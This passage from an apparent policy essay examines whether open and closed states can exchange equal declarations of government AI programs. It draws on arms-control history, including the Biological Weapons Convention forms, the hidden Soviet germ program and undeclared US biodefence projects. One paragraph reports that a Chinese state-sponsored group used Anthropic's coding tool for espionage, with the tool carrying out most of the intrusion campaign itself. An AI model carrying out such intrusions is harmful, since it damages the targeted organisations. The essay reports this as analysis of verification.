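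Iraq shows how a closed state can look guilty for reasons unrelated to the treaty. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programs also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, so each refusal raised their p in the formula.

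A closed state might turn away an AI inspector for the same reason, for example if the computers also helped protect its leaders or watch their opponents. Other governments should be careful about treating a refusal as proof of a violation. But they can't dismiss the refusal either, because a state with a banned program would give the same excuse.

Open states also have secrets that would endanger them if revealed. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing. British newspapers and Parliament had evidently not made the shortage widely known abroad. For an American government AI program, the equivalent secret might be a list of failed safety tests.

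Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. One has a free press, and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. They conclude that the second state has more to lose from inspections, which seems right. But in a declaration of government-internal AI, the difference in ownership would mostly disappear, because military or intelligence bodies would run most of the sites in either state. The remaining difference comes from the press and public records, and it may be much smaller than the example implies.

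The historical cases are persuasive about why particular governments refused inspections, but they are weaker evidence of how often the trade-off alone prevents an agreement. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, and some of them might have happened even without the trade-off.

### Why AI is a hard case

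AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, as do ships, rockets and most other things that states have tried to limit. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the difficulty of limiting such a technology depends on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

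Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's uses are hard to distinguish. If the technology is also highly integrated, that closer look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some of which changed category over time.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
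|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Mature long-range missiles: best prospects for a deal | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, but states can accept them |
| Many uses | Warships: a deal is possible with spies, satellites or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, modern space systems: the "dead zone" |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But nuclear technology is separate from most other military activity. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use them to spy on the German nuclear industry. They did not mention wider risks to their defences, and a system of inspections went ahead.

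Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, since some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they could reveal too much about American space systems. Almost every technology in the dead zone has a similar record, according to Vaynman and Volpe, though governments sometimes reject an agreement for political reasons and then blame verification.

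Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone as well. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, is a little more hopeful about large training runs. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size. Such a run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is fairly visible. But the same chips may serve a commercial laboratory one week and an intelligence agency the next. An inspector checking a single run might learn how fast the country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis.

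Daley thinks better monitoring tools could make matters worse, because software that can detect a forbidden run in power records can also reveal a laboratory's schedule. The host would then hand over less data, the other side would be less certain, and its politicians would demand more access. He doesn't claim this has happened with AI, but the pattern resembles the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Washington wanted seven inspections a year, Moscow offered three, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

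When nobody can verify limits on a technology, Vaynman and Volpe recommend managing behaviour instead, and the example ban is close to this approach. The disadvantage of the approach is that others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. The declaration would still list models and sites, so the problem of disclosure would remain.

Low distinguishability probably narrows the difference between open and closed states. Even an American auditor with the right clearance might struggle to tell a defensive cyber model from an offensive one. If outsiders can rarely recognize a banned program in either country, q is low in both and the two figures in the worked example are closer. Integration probably hurts closed states more, because their police and security services may use the same computers as the armed forces. An inspector looking for cyber weapons could then learn how the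 government watches its own citizens.

### Why the closed state may think it loses

The CIA's 1951 paper *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* examined this problem in a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and inspect each other's forces in stages. The Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it, so the CIA expected that the early stages could be arranged to teach the Americans more. It feared that the Soviet Union would gain more in the later stages, when the two sides would exchange the most sensitive information. It wanted to exclude manufacturing processes, research and the details of new weapons.

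American openness therefore made it attractive to exchange ordinary military facts but dangerous to exchange the best-kept secrets. The CIA was also "convinced" that the Soviet Union would sign in bad faith. If p is 1, the formula gives 1 whatever q and d are, so a clean record could not have reassured the CIA, though the agency could still hope to learn something from the exchange.

President Eisenhower made the Soviet Union a similar offer on 21 July 1955. Under his Open Skies plan, the two countries would have exchanged blueprints of their military installations and photographed each other's territory from the air. The terms were the same for both countries, but the plan was partly meant to lift the secrecy around the Soviet Union, as *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal, explains. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Eisenhower reasoned that the Americans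 would gain more than they lost from mutual transparency because the Soviet Union was a closed society. *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan* reports that Khrushchev called it an "espionage plot". His objection had some merit, since the Americans would have learned much more from the plan than the Soviets.

A closed government can also exaggerate how much inspections would harm it. Coe and Vaynman report that during the INF negotiations, the Soviet leadership decided its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Inspections might embarrass the generals but would barely affect the balance of power. The Americans had proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then concluded that they could not accept the same inspections themselves.

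The closed state's disadvantage varies across the items in the example declaration. China would give up more than the United States by declaring the offices in charge and the purpose of each program, because American audits already cover these in part. The United States would also give up a great deal by fully declaring its computing sites, model versions and test results, perhaps more than China if American models are better.

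Some of this risk is unavoidable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a study of monitoring technology, gives the example of an agreement that requires a list of military bases, which inspectors need but an enemy could use to choose targets. The same is true of a list of data centres. The study also names existing openness as one factor in how severe this trade-off is.

In the worked example, treaty checks in the closed state had to be about three times as effective as those in the open state to leave the same suspicion. That would mean more inspectors, or more access for them, in the country that had already revealed more new information. *Agreements Have a Clock* models each country as accepting monitoring only while its gain from cooperation exceeds its loss from being monitored. A closed state that values its secrets highly would reach that limit early. If it reaches the limit before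 its checks catch 62% of hidden programs, the other parties cannot get both equal terms and equal assurance from it.

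## Biological weapons declarations as a precedent

Since 1987, open and closed states in the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged identical forms about laboratory work that can serve either medicine or war. The 1972 treaty bans germ weapons but allows research on vaccines and other defences. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while running a huge, illegal weapons program. The United States also took part, but left out three secret projects that The New York Times exposed in 2001.

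### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft treaty in July 1969, a few months before President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program. The draft would have banned research and provided for on-site inspection. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions when they settled the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) explains in his statement to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

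The remaining ban depends on purpose. A state may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it may not keep types or quantities of germs that have no protective or peaceful justification, so the same culture can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The example AI ban has the same difficulty, because it forbids certain uses of a model but not the model itself.

A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The treaty has 189 parties but no international organization to implement it, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The unit has a handful of staff, who organize meetings and collect the declaration forms.

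### What states put on the forms

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts. They called these exchanges confidence-building measures. In 1991 they added declarations of relevant laws, vaccine factories and past weapons programs, and began asking for details of current biodefence work.

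The United Nations published the blank forms in the 1991 conference's final document. Much of the biodefence section resembles the example AI declaration.

| Example AI declaration | Nearest entry on the 1991 biodefence forms |
|---|---|
| Programs and responsible bodies | Objectives, funding and an organization chart |
| Computing sites | Address and laboratory floor area at each level of containment |
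| Models and suppliers | Types of microorganism studied; share of funds going to contractors |
| Permitted uses | Summary of the defence work at each site |
| Safety tests passed | No close equivalent |

A state fills in a separate sheet for each site that devotes a "substantial proportion" of its resources to biodefence. The forms do not define "substantial", so each government can decide for itself. The parties have hardly changed the forms since 1991, apart from dropping the one on scientific contacts in 2011.

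Filing is politically but not legally binding. A record 113 states, about 60% of the parties, filed in 2024, and 108 had filed by 12 September 2025. The support unit's chief told a meeting in August 2025 that 35 parties had never filed, down from 62 in 2020, and that about 65% of that year's filings were open only to other governments, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). Journalists and university researchers could not check those filings.

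Few of the officials who prepare the forms regularly read those of other countries. When the unit polled about 60 of them at a 2024 workshop, 29% said they never looked at other states' forms, 30% hardly ever did, and 7% did so regularly. The poll did not cover intelligence agencies, which may read a rival's forms much more carefully.

Many of these officials also lack the legal authority to demand information from other parts of their own governments, the chief said. A state may omit a military laboratory, for example, because its health ministry could not make the army answer. He warned that the forms are not "a substitute for verification". *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also reports doubts about the forms' accuracy and little analysis of their contents.

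### How the Soviet program stayed hidden

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. According to Leitenberg, the program grew to include 40 to 50 research and production sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. The sites belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a new, ostensibly civilian organization. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls it by far the world's largest program of its kind.

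Outsiders had one large clue, an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. American officials suspected a leak. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Other governments had no right to inspect, so they could not determine which explanation was right.

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain while visiting France. According to his Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), he described a network of secret laboratories where several thousand scientists and technicians worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and Ebola. He defected almost eighteen years after the decision to expand the program and more than fourteen years after the treaty came into force. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's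 deputy director, provided further details when he defected in 1992.

Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet government about its biological weapons program in March 1990. According to Leitenberg, they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister to end it as many as fifteen more times by July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the program existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The papers also show that his knowledge was limited, because military officials habitually lied to the Politburo.

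The public did not hear Pasechnik's story for more than three years. When the treaty's parties met in September 1991 to expand the declaration forms, their final document recorded that nobody had ever used the complaint procedure. Two of the governments present knew that a third was breaking the treaty, and most of the others probably did not. A defector's evidence can thus change what one or two rivals believe while everyone else still has only the false declaration to rely on.

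### What Russia admitted in 1992

In its 1992 filing on the new form for past programs, Russia acknowledged an offensive program that had continued until March of that year. But it described Biopreparat as a maker of medicines and protective products that lacked the facilities to produce weapons agents, which contradicted what Biopreparat's former managers had told the West. Some other Russian statements from the period are often taken for confessions but did not include an admission that anyone had violated the treaty.

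Even the closing date was in doubt, because further defectors reported that work was continuing. Britain and the United States said so publicly in September 1992, and Russia then signed a joint statement with them that promised access to its military biological sites. Talks on arranging the visits continued until 1996 and failed. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

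Russian officials later withdrew much of the admission. President Boris Yeltsin had accepted in 1992 that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk deaths, but in 1997 the Russian delegation in Geneva again blamed them on meat. Zilinskas writes that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have said the program was purely defensive.

Nearly everything outsiders know about the Soviet program comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. According to Zilinskas, no officer from the military side has spoken about the program except to deny it or its purpose. Soviet documents on it remain classified. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the main history of the program, are therefore uncertain about the present situation. In passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they say that Russia may have kept parts of an offensive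 program, but also that things may be better than outsiders fear.

### What the Soviet Union learned from American openness

American openness gave the Soviet program some practical help. Leitenberg reports that the Pentagon published technical details of its biological munitions in 1962 and 1972, and that Soviet weapon designers apparently copied them. Two books by an American scientist who had worked on the wartime program also helped them. All of this information became available without any treaty inspections in the United States.

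Openness did less to reassure Moscow that the American program had ended. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent. After November 1969, some of it claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work, and the messages continued until mid-1971. No such program existed, and Soviet intelligence never found one, although it could search the American press, Congress and published budgets.

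The false messages may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the messages did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. Still, a government as certain of its rival's bad faith as the CIA was in 1951 can treat a search that finds nothing as proof that the rival has hidden its program well.

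### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

When Russia promised access to its laboratories in September 1992, an American official dismissed the idea of a reciprocal gesture, telling the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Russia had a 20-year violation to deal with, while the United States had been "in full compliance". In 2001, reporters gave other governments a reason to examine that claim.

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in The New York Times on 4 September 2001, revealed three secret projects. Under Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb without the fuse and other parts a working weapon would need. Under Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see how easily terrorists might do the same. Both tests used harmless substitutes for real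 agents. Under Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce an altered strain of anthrax, first made by Russian scientists, and test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The United States had not listed the projects on its annual forms. Whether it should have depends on how one reads the requirements. A state must summarize the "principal" activities of its biodefence program, including work by contractors, and a government could argue that a small feasibility test is not a principal activity. But an undeclared germ factory in a desert was bound to raise suspicion, which the parties had created the forms to reduce. Former Clinton officials told the Times that even the White House had not known the full extent of the work, so whoever prepared the American forms may not have known either.

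The legal dispute was mostly about the bomb. The treaty's exception for protective work applies to germs and toxins, but a separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Critics argued that this clause has no exception for defence, so a state may not build a germ bomb even to study it. Defenders answered that the CIA's model had no hostile purpose and could not have worked as a weapon. The Pentagon's spokeswoman said the United States had complied with the treaty in all instances, according to International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001).

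Leitenberg earlier proposed judging a national program by its intent, but he acknowledges on a page hosted by the Federation of American Scientists that this test is circular. An outsider must already know that the program is defensive to conclude that a project within it is. American officials would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia if someone had found an undeclared model bomb there.

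Foreign governments said little about the disclosures, as Brugger (2001) reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. This is weak evidence that such exposure does not harm an open state, because the attacks of 11 September came a week after the story and letters containing anthrax began killing Americans in October. Few allies would have objected to American biodefence at that moment.

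### Why the United States rejected inspections

The disclosures also cast doubt on a decision the United States had announced six weeks earlier. Since 1995, the treaty's parties had been negotiating a protocol that would add compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. By July 2001, they had a 210-page draft.

On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the proposed protocol, saying it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (Washington File, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) also reports concerns about American biodefence and the export controls that some states apply jointly. The United States also refused to keep negotiating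 on any similar text (Rissanen, *United States Rejects Protocol*, 2001).

Inspections can be too weak to catch cheats and still expose an honest laboratory's secrets. Inspectors who visit a declared site learn about its vaccines and equipment, while a cheat can keep its weapons work at a site it never declares. This is a particularly bad form of the transparency-security trade-off, because the honest party bears most of the burden.

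Supporters of the protocol thought that the United States was asking too much of it. James Leonard, a former American ambassador who had helped negotiate the original treaty, accepted that the draft was imperfect but told a House hearing on 10 July that completing it would leave American security "enhanced" (introduction to Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the rejection a "huge mistake" based on illogical assessments. A cheating state that had to declare more sites and expect visitors there would have more false statements to keep consistent, even if no single visit were likely to find a weapon.

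The European Union said it wanted to preserve the chance of an agreement, but the negotiations collapsed. They might have failed anyway, because other states were withholding consent until they got concessions that would have weakened the existing treaty.

Administration officials said in the Times report that the need to keep such projects secret had been a significant factor in the rejection, a reason the official statement had mentioned only in general terms. Under the draft, inspectors might have visited the Ohio laboratory of the contractor chosen to make the altered anthrax. So an open state did turn down equal terms for inspections, partly to protect secret work, but it continued to file the forms.

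The parties are still discussing what to add to the treaty. A working group that began meeting in 2023 has until December 2026 to finish its recommendations, and in August it still had much to do, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). One idea, recorded in a 2022 conference paper published by the United Nations, is a new form for declaring biodefence work that a state carries out abroad. Russia has pressed for such a form while accusing the United States of weapons research in Ukraine. Every state would receive the same form, but a country that openly funds laboratories overseas would have the most to report.

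### What carries over to AI

The argument over the CIA's model bomb could easily recur with AI. Suppose a Pentagon team uses an AI model to design a cyberattack on a copy of a power grid so that engineers can learn to stop it, and another team asks one for ways to defeat a vaccine. Both teams could call their work defensive, but both would have used AI to do something the example agreement is meant to prevent. Negotiators would have to decide in advance whether a state may test such attacks and whether it must declare the tests. The 1972 treaty left the first question open to dispute, and the 1991 forms left the second open.

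Small AI programs are at least as easy to hide as small biological weapons programs. Bacchus needed a building, some commercial equipment and a few people. A team adapting a downloaded model could do without the building. It would also have no dangerous germs to escape, so no outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk would give it away. A stolen or misused model might still cause damage elsewhere, but investigators would first have to trace the damage to its source.

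Other states depend heavily on insiders to learn about both kinds of program. The American projects were tiny, yet they became public about four years after Clear Vision began in 1997. The Soviet program employed thousands of people and ran more than four times as long before Pasechnik described it, and he told a foreign government, not a newspaper. This fits the claim that outsiders learn more about open states, but the comparison covers only two countries and only the secrets that came out.

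Some weaknesses of the biological forms may not carry over to AI. Governments would probably read declarations more closely under an agreement between a few rivals than under a treaty with 189 parties. Delay, however, would be a greater problem for AI. The biological forms are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, so an entry for January can be more than fifteen months old by the deadline. An army may replace its AI model twice in that time, whereas a laboratory changes little.

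Training large AI models, unlike making biological weapons, also requires data centres that satellites can see. Other states could therefore more easily challenge a declaration that left out a large site, but this would help little against the misuse of an existing model.

The Soviet program shows that seeing even a large site may not reveal its purpose. Satellites could photograph the program's plants, but some could plausibly be explained as vaccine or medicine factories, and other governments needed Pasechnik to tell them what the buildings were for. They would likewise need an insider to tell them how a data centre with both civilian and military customers was being used.

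## Why an open society might refuse equal declarations, and the replies

In 2001 the United States rejected compulsory declarations and visits for biological laboratories, but it kept filing the voluntary forms. It could likewise reject an agreement on government AI or file declarations under one. Opponents already have an argument for refusing, which concerns who would comply afterwards more than what governments would have to declare.

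### The argument for refusal

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the case bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research institute in Virginia, which published the essay in July. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it trails the United States in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so rules that slow everyone down would help it catch up. The second is that it intends to cheat while Americans more or less obey the rules. American law generally enforces treaties at home, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own people did not comply. They see the same pattern in trade, where they say China enjoys access to foreign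 markets and uses state power to avoid its own obligations.

If the Senate approved the example agreement, Pentagon lawyers would write instructions for every office that runs a model, and an inspector general could check whether the offices followed them. A contractor's engineer who saw a violation could tell a congressional committee. In China, the party leadership could quietly exempt a cyber unit, and no court would hear a complaint. A senator who voted for the agreement would accept a real restriction on the United States in return for a promise that nobody inside China could enforce.

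Christopher Ford, who later oversaw nonproliferation policy at the State Department, described the underlying attitude in *Wellen and Ford*, an online exchange. He wrote that conservatives tend to have less trust in an adversary's good faith and to doubt that illegality alone will deter a violation. If the other side meant well, its weapons would not be much of a worry.

Recent history gives this view some support. In September 2017, international inspectors confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. About five months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The United States was still destroying its own declared stock, years behind schedule, and finished only in 2023. If Britain was right, Russia's declaration was false,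 while the United States, the more open state, was embarrassed by an honest one.

### Would American institutions prevent cheating?

Dodge and Hochberg overstate the case when they claim that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" on Cold War treaties. The United States left three secret biodefence projects off its declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which comes close to being a counterexample. An agency that interprets a ban loosely and classifies the resulting work may go unchallenged for years.

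Their own example of the Treaty of Versailles also weakens the argument. Germany began violating the treaty's limits on its armed forces in the 1920s, when it was a republic with elections and a critical press. In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article about secret military aviation. Two years later a court convicted the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, of betraying secrets, and German institutions let the violation continue.

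Dodge and Hochberg also write that other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond. If so, better information would not have saved the treaty. This is a serious objection to arms control in general, but it applies to a cheating democracy as much as to a cheating dictatorship.

An open state that keeps its word can still leave an agreement when it decides the other side has not. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The damage from one-sided compliance therefore depends on how long the cheating goes unnoticed and how much the cheater gains in that time. With missiles, that gain may build up over years of production, but a state that secretly used a model to design a pathogen might get most of the benefit in a few weeks.

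Fear of retaliation may matter more than domestic law. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington defence research institute CNAS, reviews past attempts to restrain weapons and concludes that armies hold back in wartime because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. Closed states can fear retaliation too. But the victim has to know who attacked, and after a cyberattack a government often cannot be sure.

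### Could anyone catch the closed state?

The essay's account of current AI competition includes evidence that China cannot hide everything it wants to. It cites a Reuters review of more than 50 public Chinese tenders, which found at least eleven organizations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. It also reports that Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool for espionage in 2025. The tool carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign by itself. The campaign had about 30 targets, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

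A private American company exposed a closed state's secret use of AI because the hackers were using the company's service. If China had declared that none of its agencies used AI for intrusions, other parties would have had good reason to challenge the statement. They could not count on another such exposure, because a Chinese unit running a Chinese model on its own servers would leave no records with an American supplier.

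Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson, that verification is almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (According to a note at the end, Claude largely wrote this part of the essay and the authors edited it.) A model's many uses make both countries hard to check, which weakens the claim that only Americans would be caught.

### What would the United States lose by declaring?

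In much of the essay, Dodge and Hochberg criticize agreements that would slow AI development or spread the technology. The example agreement would do neither. The United States could exchange declarations and still build the best models it can and deny China advanced chips, as they recommend. Their point about helping a laggard catch up therefore matters little here, but their point about cheating still applies to the ban on use.

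Some of the American declaration would repeat what GAO has already published, while most of a true Chinese one would be new. Even a false Chinese entry would give foreign analysts a fixed statement to compare with tenders, leaks and satellite images.

This reply fails for computing sites, model versions and test results, which American auditors do not publish. Dodge and Hochberg warn that an unscrupulous party to an arms treaty can learn more about the other side's weapons than the honest party does. If China gave false test results and the United States gave true ones, China would likewise learn more about American AI systems than the United States learned about Chinese ones.

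An open state might gain credibility in return. Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* that democracies cannot easily bluff or deceive because their politics are open to outside scrutiny. This weakens them in bargaining but makes their promises more credible. Lipson adds that independent officials constrain democratic leaders, who also suffer politically if they abandon a public commitment. On this view, the exposure that Dodge and Hochberg count as a handicap also makes an American commitment valuable to other states.

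But Lipson was explaining why democracies keep peace with one another, so his argument does not show that a democracy gains from a deal with a closed state. Other scholars doubt that democracies keep their word better than other states. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* argues that the long life of democratic alliances does not prove this, since democracies may have more need of formal commitments. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attribute reliability to geopolitical circumstances and to how many chances a state has to break its promises.

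These studies concern promises about future conduct, whereas a declaration mostly states present facts. Auditors and reporters can make it risky for a president to lie about which programs exist, but they cannot make the next president stay in the agreement. China might reasonably believe an American list of models and still doubt that the United States would honour the ban after the next election.

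A rival also has to be willing to believe the evidence, as Moscow was not when the United States gave up germ weapons.

### Why Moscow called inspection espionage

Closed states also have an argument for refusing. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the Soviet version to June 1946. The United States proposed that an international authority gain control of atomic energy in stages before America gave up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning the bombs first and working out the controls afterwards. The Americans thought a promise to disarm meant nothing without controls, while the Soviets regarded inspecting weapons that nobody had agreed to give up as spying.

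The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. His criticism would also apply to the example AI agreement, which asks states to list their models and data centres but does not require them to give up any.

Besides its habit of secrecy, the Soviet Union had a military reason to oppose Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal. The United States already had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces, according to documents that SIPRI cites. The Air Force lacked accurate information about where to aim them, and photographs from flights over Soviet territory would have supplied it. The same photographs could also have reduced fear of a surprise attack, as Eisenhower said.

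The United States proposed intrusive inspection more often than the Soviet Union did, but it made some of these offers expecting the other side to refuse. In one historical compilation, 20 of the 22 American verification proposals included intrusive methods, compared with six of nine Soviet ones. President Nixon told his chief SALT negotiator to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. Asked whether Americans would welcome communist inspectors in defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby doubted that Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

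In May 1955 the Soviet Union moved a long way towards the Western position. It offered international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields from the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate welcomed the change, but the United States broke off the talks a week later and then withdrew its earlier proposals. An open state may ask for transparency partly because it expects a refusal, and may be unprepared if the other side accepts.

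### Why China says intentions matter more

China has argued that equal transparency favours the stronger side. Beijing Review (2012) explained that a strong country deters its enemies by showing what it has, while a weak one becomes more vulnerable when it exposes its limited forces, so the same standard should not apply to both. The magazine is state-run, but the military logic is sound. Until 2006, China had only about 20 missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States, according to The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014). They sat in silos and took hours to fuel. An American planner who knew their exact number and locations could have hoped to destroy them all.

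Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, defended "a certain degree of ambiguity" about warhead numbers in a 2020 interview reported by the South China Morning Post, citing American hostility and an American arsenal of about 6,000 warheads. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control, its first in 20 years, says transparency about nuclear weapons must be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions. It ranks openness about intentions and policies above openness about capabilities, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*.

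The obvious reply is that other states cannot verify intentions the way they can count missiles. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, for example, is clear but almost impossible to check in peacetime. In the example AI declaration, the entry on permitted uses is the closest to a statement of policy, so China might fill it in more willingly than the entry on computing sites. American officials would probably value the entry on computing sites more.

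Dodge and Hochberg argue that the weaker AI power would gain from an agreement, but by China's reasoning in Beijing Review, it would lose. Both can be right, because limits on development hold back the leader more, while disclosure exposes the weaker side's gaps. If China is behind, an agreement that required declarations but didn't limit development would subject it to the disclosure it dislikes without the limits Dodge and Hochberg think it wants.

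### What governments have accepted and refused

The test ban talks of 1963 stalled with the United States asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offering three. Any quota would have applied equally to both countries. The United States had originally wanted to inspect any unidentified tremor, then asked for 20 inspections a year, and later eight. The Soviet Union had at first offered none. SIPRI reports that the Americans had a secret fallback of six, and that a growing number of American experts thought three would be enough to deter cheating. The Soviet Union also suggested placing unmanned seismic stations on each side's territory, which the United States did not accept.

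The two governments disagreed about how much inspection was worth its drawbacks, which seemed greater to Moscow, but neither was refusing equal terms as such. The failure to agree also did some damage to talks on verifying chemical and biological weapons bans. Those talks floundered after the dispute, according to *Arms Control and Verification* (2021), because remote sensors could not verify compliance and the two sides could not agree on inspections.

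Closed states have sometimes accepted equal disclosure. Late in the 1970s negotiations over the SALT II treaty, which the US Senate never voted on, the Soviet Union handed over official figures for its heavy bombers and missile launchers. The head of its delegation told his American counterpart that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". American satellites had already counted most of these weapons, so the figures were useful mainly as an agreed starting point for later talks.

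The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further. Each side listed its missiles and their locations and let inspectors check the list. The Soviet Union declared far more missiles and destroyed 1,846, compared with 846 on the American side. But the Soviet list left out SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty eliminated, that were held by East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Those countries disclosed the missiles only in 1990, after their communist governments had fallen. Moscow said it had transferred them before signing.

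In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification arrangements of 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose. The INF Treaty scored 54 and its successors on long-range weapons scored slightly higher, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The researchers attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides were equally able and eager to demand strong checks. But the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 49, even though only Iran had to open its nuclear sites. Iran, a closed state, accepted this unequal inspection because it wanted relief from sanctions.

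An open state can accept equal terms and then weaken them in its own favour, as the United States did with the chemical weapons treaty. In April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty with 28 conditions, one of which forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exemption, and specialists warned that other governments could claim the same right. An American law on AI declarations could easily add similar protections for intelligence agencies.

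In 1997 China and eight other states agreed on voluntary guidelines for civil plutonium, under which each reports its stock every year. China reported about 41 kilograms for the end of 2016, roughly five bombs' worth by the usual international measure, and then stopped reporting, though it never formally left the arrangement. In the same years it was building fast reactors and reprocessing plants and expanding its nuclear arsenal, which gave other governments more reason to want the figures. If China were secretive mainly because it was weak, it should have become more open as its arsenal grew.

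No domestic institution could make China resume its reports, much as Dodge and Hochberg would expect, but everyone could see that the reports had stopped. A missed annual declaration on AI would be just as visible, although a state that wanted to avoid attention could submit an outdated one.

### Who has to be convinced

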